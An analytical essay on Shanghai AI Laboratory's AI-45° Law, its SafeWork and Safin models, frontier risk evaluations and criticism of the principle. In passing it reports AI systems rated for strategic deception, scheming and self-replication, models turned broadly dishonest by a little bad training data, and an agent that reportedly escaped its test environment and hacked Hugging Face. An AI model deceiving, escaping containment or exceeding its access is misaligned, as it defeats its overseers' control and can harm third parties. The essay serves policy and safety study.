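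In one experiment, outside supervision still raised the safety score on the laboratory's own prompts from 77.1 to 93.8. Separate models scored four possible continuations at each step and picked the best. This fits the intervenable layer of the Causal Ladder, and it also suggests that built-in safety was far from sufficient on its own.

### Safin-1 and safety in the architecture

SafeWork-R1 is an awkward fit for the slogan "Make Safe AI". Alibaba had already built the base model, and the laboratory added safety afterwards through more training, which is close to how Sun and colleagues define "Make AI Safe". SafeLadder changes how the added safety works by training the model to reason about risks as it answers.

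*Safin-1* (2026), by the laboratory's Safin Team, describes a newer model family that does not carry the SafeWork name. A model with this design saves snapshots of its internal memory as it reads and can return to the relevant ones later. The team then added a "Safety State", a learned memory that sits among the snapshots. The model adjusts how much it draws on this memory at each word.

The new design raised average scores on ten capability tests from 66.79 to 69.20 in a small model and from 76.25 to 78.35 in a larger one. The Safety State cut the success rate of attempts to trick the models by 42.3 percent in the small model and 52.3 percent in the larger one. It also caused far fewer unnecessary refusals than a standard method of adding safety training.

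So both safety and capability improved, but through different parts. The capability gains came from the memory design and further training, and the team added the Safety State afterwards while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The Safety State can be detached without changing anything else, which is convenient for researchers but means that anyone with a copy of the model could run it without the safety part. The team calls the work an initial exploration.

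### The risk evaluations

A model that is good at refusing harmful requests and giving sound moral answers could still deceive its developers, copy itself to another computer or help someone break into a network. The red lines concern dangers of this kind, and the laboratory tests for them under SafeWork-F, its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI.

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks that arise from how society uses AI. It assesses each danger by where the model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes the harm possible. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is less dangerous on an isolated test machine than with internet access and a criminal giving the instructions.

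*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 18 models in July 2025. It used the yellow and red lines to create three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer has to suspend development, deployment or both until the risk comes down.

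| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
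| Collusion between AI systems | No zone given |

No model reached the red zone, but Chen and colleagues found that newer models had gradually falling safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. This seems to support Zhou's view that safety is losing ground, though a lower cyber score may just mean that a model has become better at hacking, since the cyber tests measure whether it can break into systems. If so, the two axes of Zhou's chart are not independent, because some gains in capability automatically count as losses of safety. Developers would then have to improve their safeguards just to stay at the same height on the chart.

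Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the evaluation in February 2026 with 13 models released by the end of January. They covered five of the seven areas again, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. They also tested remedies, which the 2025 edition mostly did not. Their overview table no longer gives a zone for each risk, so it is harder to see whether models have moved closer to a red line.

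Persuasion remained the clearest concern. According to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, models shifted opinions in 82 to 99 percent of attempts. Liu and colleagues also found that a model could become dishonest across many subjects if only 1 to 5 percent of its training data was bad. They found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents add to their own memory and tools, which supports the laboratory's case against relying on safeguards added at the end.

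Cyber offence looked less worrying. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.59 out of 1 on attacks involving a single flaw but only 0.133 on attacks that required a chain of steps. AI45Lab concluded that no model could complete a full multi-stage attack. It also wrote that every model failed against defended targets, although three of them scored 0.333 on those targets in its own table.

The February edition covered only models released by 31 January 2026, and the green rating for cyber offence is older still, so neither can be assumed to apply to today's best models.

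Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI have since written a separate framework for models that anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory did not test SafeWork-R1, its own showcase for the AI-45° Law, in either edition of its risk evaluation, so neither edition shows whether the model crosses the yellow or red lines.

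## Reception, and the arguments for and against the principle

The laboratory's own staff are still the main users of the AI-45° Law. They built SafeWork and *R²AI* around it. The law also appears in *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph of more than 300 pages on AI that acts in the physical world, which the laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team wrote.

State media have promoted the law abroad. Xinhua Silk Road reported in August 2025 that the law had drawn positive responses from the international community, but it didn't name anyone who had responded. Its examples are the laboratory's own presentations, such as Zhou's talk in Venice in 2024 and his colleague Lu Chaochao's in Singapore in April 2025.

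The clearest outside endorsement came from Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, he presented the law as a leading example of Chinese thinking about frontier safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia treats the SafeWork projects as concrete follow-ups to the law, but it co-wrote the laboratory's risk framework, so it has a stake in the work.

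The warmest foreign account is The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, in which the American podcaster Nathan Labenz reports on two weeks he spent in China in July 2026. In the written notes, the 45-degree line is "the organizing idea in Chinese AI safety". On air, Labenz more cautiously called it one fairly widely accepted principle. He had promised not to name the people he met, so listeners can't tell how many of them use the idea or whether any of them work outside Zhou's circle.

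Foreign analysts have taken more interest in the laboratory's risk tests than in the law. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the tests and the framework behind them a significant step forward for China. It also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw in them a convergence with British and American methods. The laboratory used the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Neither the article nor the five specialists who discussed the 2026 conference in DigiChina's *Forum* mention the law. This is not surprising, because foreign researchers can reuse a test for self-replication without holding any view about the 45° line on Zhou's chart.

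*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Zhou on the steering committee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but this doesn't commit the other members to his principle.

### The official formula

The law fits Chinese policy very well. In his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping used the standard phrase 发展与安全并重, which gives equal weight to development and safety. Trivium China, in *Regulating open source* (2026), interpreted the whole speech as an exercise in balancing the two. Xi also came close to Zhou's idea of matching rates. In Sheehan's literal translation (*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, 2026), he said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve the measures that prevent loss of control.

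Xi did not name the law, and the resemblance is weak evidence that he had it in mind, because he and Zhou could both be drawing on the same official vocabulary. The resemblance is still useful to the laboratory, since Sheehan notes that people across the Chinese system gain an advantage in regulatory fights and grant applications when they can tie their work to Xi's words.

In practice, China may not give safety and capability the equal weight they received in the speech. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. In the DigiChina discussion, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said China still imposed only modest requirements on foundation models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, however, expected tighter rules after the speech.

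### Criticism by name

Published criticism that names the law is hard to find. One exception is Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay by a sympathetic reader of Chinese sources. Logogram credits Zhou with backing his words by supporting one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers, but criticizes the methods built under the law. In Logogram's view, the Causal Ladder separates very similar techniques, such as unlearning and human-feedback training, and lists research goals as if they were ready-to-use tools. Logogram also sees no obvious difference between SafeWork-R1's training and what other developers do.

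Logogram doesn't dispute the slope but questions its originality. Shortly before Zhou's speech, the American evaluation group METR had published a similar graph, with dangerous capabilities on the horizontal axis and protective measures on the vertical. Logogram thinks this graph may have influenced him. If so, he made an important change, because general capability is much broader than dangerous capability. For example, a model that gets better at translating poetry moves right on Zhou's chart but not on METR's.

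The law depends on four claims: that safety lags behind capability, that the two can rise together, that safety should not stay ahead for long, and that a principle can guide developers without a set condition for action or anyone to enforce it. The objections below challenge these claims. Most follow from the law's own logic or come from people who were not discussing it.

### Does safety lag, and on what scale?

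Sun and colleagues support the first claim by reproducing a benchmark website's chart of leading models. They report that GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 all score much higher on capability than on safety, and that the gap is widening. They conclude that current safety methods can't scale with capability.

The chart doesn't support that conclusion, because a 45-degree slope has no meaning unless both axes share a unit. If a developer's older model scores 60 for capability and 50 for safety, and its newer one scores 80 and 60, safety has risen half as much as capability. Marking the same capability tests out of 50 instead of 100 would change the capability scores to 30 and 40, so both gains would be 10 points and the slope would be 45 degrees.

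| Capability scale | Older model (capability, safety) | Newer model (capability, safety) | Direction of movement | Position of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 | 60, 50 | 80, 60 | About 27 degrees | From 10 points behind to 20 behind |
| Out of 50 | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 45 degrees | 20 points ahead both times |

*The numbers are illustrative and measure no real system.*

The developer violates the AI-45° Law by a wider margin with each model on the first scale, but follows it exactly on the second with the same models. Whenever safety and capability scores both rise, some choice of scale will produce a 45-degree line.

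Scoring everything as a percentage doesn't solve this, because the scores then depend on how hard the questions are. Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 fall well below the line on the *R²AI* chart, but versions of both were close to it on the tests in *SafeWork-R1*. Percentages also stop at 100, so once models can answer nearly every question on a capability test, safety will seem to catch up even if actual capability is still growing exponentially.

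Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform plots capability against safety for 47 models. The Cognitive Revolution reports that closed models, mostly American, sit at or a little above the 45° line, while downloadable open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. Labenz said he had not traced what these composite scores mean for a model's behaviour. The ranking is more trustworthy than the line because Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who studies how easily people can trick models into misbehaving, independently found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to trick and the Chinese ones the easiest.

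Even a good score may measure the wrong thing, because a company's service can be safer than its model. Some Chinese chatbots, for example, use a separate monitor that deletes an answer while the user is reading it. Measuring the service is reasonable, since Chinese rules mostly apply to services. But somebody who downloads the model can run it without the monitor, and then the model's own score matters more.

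Another question is what the safety axis should measure. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. According to Sheehan, China's first technical document on emergencies involving generative AI dealt mainly with risks from content. A developer could score well on a test of forbidden content and badly on one of deception, and an average would hide the difference. Concordia AI's monitoring suggests that this concern is real. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia treats honesty as an early indicator of loss-of-control risk, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the models scored below 50 on an honesty test and only four scored above 80.

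Safety tests can also measure capability by accident. To warn a user about a danger in a photograph, a model has to understand the photograph, so better vision alone may raise its safety score. In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere found that scores on many popular safety tests rose closely with general capability, and they called the resulting false impression of progress "safetywashing". A developer could follow the 45-degree line on such tests without doing any safety work.

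None of this shows that safety is keeping up, and there is good support for the lag besides Zhou's chart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes capabilities accelerating while efforts to reduce the risks fall behind, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), no company earned better than a C− for preparing against existential risks. These are expert judgements and don't measure how far safety is from the 45° line. India's technology minister wrote in his foreword to Bengio's report that risk management still had few quantitative benchmarks, which is a serious obstacle for a principle stated as an angle.

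The best repair would be to define safety by what capability requires. A safety level of 70 would then mean safeguards good enough for a system with a capability of 70, and a system on the line would have just enough. Labenz explains the law in roughly this way. Zhou moved toward this definition in July 2025, when he proposed five levels of AGI with matching safety standards. At the fourth, where a system outperforms 99 percent of human experts in many fields, he wanted safety mechanisms that adapt as the system does. This definition gives the line a meaning, but the hard part is then deciding which safeguards are enough at each level, and the 45° angle doesn't help with that.

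### Can both rise together?

The laboratory's evidence for the second claim is SafeWork-R1, which improved on most safety and capability tests, but there was no comparison model to isolate the effect of the safety training. Researchers outside the laboratory reported that training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples released in 2025, raised the safety scores of reasoning models by about 40 percent on average and lowered their reasoning scores by about 1 percent. A developer can easily make up a loss that small with other training. The two results are therefore compatible, because safety training may slightly reduce capability while a model's total capability still rises.

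Comparisons between companies suggest that safety and capability can advance together. Labenz describes OpenAI and Anthropic as leading on both capability and safeguards, though they may simply have more money and staff for both. Labenz had the impression that established Chinese technology companies did more safety work than start-ups racing to catch up, perhaps because they had more to lose or could better afford it. At a start-up, safety work may take researchers and computing power away from the next model, and benchmarks don't measure that loss.

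Other senior Chinese scientists disagree about how much safety and capability conflict. Logogram quotes Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the field in China, as saying that machines can't become intelligent while remaining completely under human control, because they need some freedom and initiative. If he is right, the conflict will get worse as systems become more autonomous, and results from a question-answering model like SafeWork-R1 are weak evidence about it. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, is closer to Zhou. He thinks people should strengthen safeguards rather than weaken AI's capabilities. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but doubted that this was achievable.

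For dangerous skills, the conflict is partly a matter of definition. At an event around the 2026 conference, Labenz saw researchers present a method for confining hazardous knowledge to parts of a model that an operator could then switch off. A model that can no longer help to design a pathogen is safer but also, strictly speaking, less capable, so it moves up and to the left on Zhou's chart. Few people would call that a loss, which is another reason to prefer METR's horizontal axis to Zhou's.

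### Should safety ever stay ahead?

The ceiling on safety is the weakest part of the law. Sun and colleagues say that staying below the line raises the risk of catastrophic misalignment, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". These harms are very unequal, because a developer can release a delayed product later, while a catastrophe may be irreversible. Yet the law treats a long period on either side of the line as a fault.

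The inequality matters because developers can't measure exactly how much safety a system needs. Suppose the line marks just enough safety, and their estimates are off by a typical 10 points in either direction (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10). Let each point too little cost H and each point too much cost D. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, they should accept this chance of falling short:

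P(too little safety) = D / (D + H)

If a shortfall and an excess are equally bad, developers should accept a 50 percent chance of a shortfall and aim for the line. If a shortfall is 99 times as bad as an excess, they should accept only a 1 percent chance and aim about 23 points above the line. They should do this for every model, so most models would stay above the line as long as the uncertainty lasts.

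The safety a system needs may also grow faster than its capability. Suppose each new generation of a model can do twice as much harm when it fails and is given twice as many tasks. Even if the developer halves the failure rate each time, which might seem like keeping pace, the expected harm doubles with every generation. To hold it steady, the developer has to cut the failure rate to a quarter of its previous level each time.

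Defenders of the law can answer that the red lines already deal with catastrophe. This is convincing for dangers that scientists have listed and can test for, but less so for unforeseen dangers, where a margin of extra safety would help most. Relying on red lines also requires developers to notice one before they cross it. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, told Yicai Global (*Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026) that AI may have crossed some red lines in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face.

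Another defence of the ceiling is that people can waste effort on safety for systems that don't exist yet. Labenz reads the ceiling this way, and the argument has some merit, since safeguards designed for an imagined system may not suit the real one. But some safety research takes years, so if developers begin only when the capability arrives, they will spend those years below the 45° line.

In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang called for developers to put more energy and resources into testing models for reliability and security than into extending their capabilities. He compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research funding now goes to safety. He didn't mention the law, but while safety is behind, both he and Zhou want it to grow faster than capability. In June 2026 Zhou repeated his complaint about late safeguards in the magazine of China's internet regulator, according to Trivium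 China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). They would disagree only once safety had caught up. Under Zhou's rule, developers would then stop favouring it, whereas the nuclear industry in Zhang's comparison still puts safety first decades after its worst accidents.

The ceiling therefore has little practical effect for now. Its main effect may be political, because it reassures officials and companies that the law will not be used to argue for stopping AI development. The principle would be almost as useful a guide to safety without it.

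### A rule without a trigger

Responsible scaling policies have written thresholds, which Zhou's principle lacks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November 2026 and proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A regulator could easily check whether a company had waited. But written thresholds only work if companies honour them. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached red lines, and that some of them cited what competitors might do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found many of their commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do. Zhou's principle avoids broken pledges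 of this kind mainly because it makes no specific commitments.

A general principle can still be useful because it can shape what a laboratory funds and how officials think, as Huo's speech suggests, and it won't go out of date when a new danger appears. It could also come to be enforced through national standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou now chairs an AI safety group within TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its vice-chairs include officials from the country's cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. But a standard would have to turn the principle into specific tests and pass marks, which would make it much like a threshold policy backed by the state.

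The Chinese state has shown that it can restrict AI companies. Labenz recounts that it kept them from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the rules. Chinese developers have been less willing to bind themselves. Those that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had not fulfilled them when AI Frontiers checked in 2025. Labenz's best guess is that the government and the companies both regard setting standards as the government's job. If so, a principle that no one enforces suits China particularly poorly, because companies there will wait for the regulator.

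The hardest case is a developer whose safety work can't keep up with capability however much it spends. Taken literally, the law then requires slower development, because only that will bring the system back to the line. Zhou didn't draw this conclusion in his speech, and his comparison with climbers suggests the opposite. The laboratory accepts stopping in an emergency, both in *R²AI* and in its risk framework. But between the 45-degree line and the red line, a developer can fall further behind on safety with every model without the law ever clearly requiring it to slow down.
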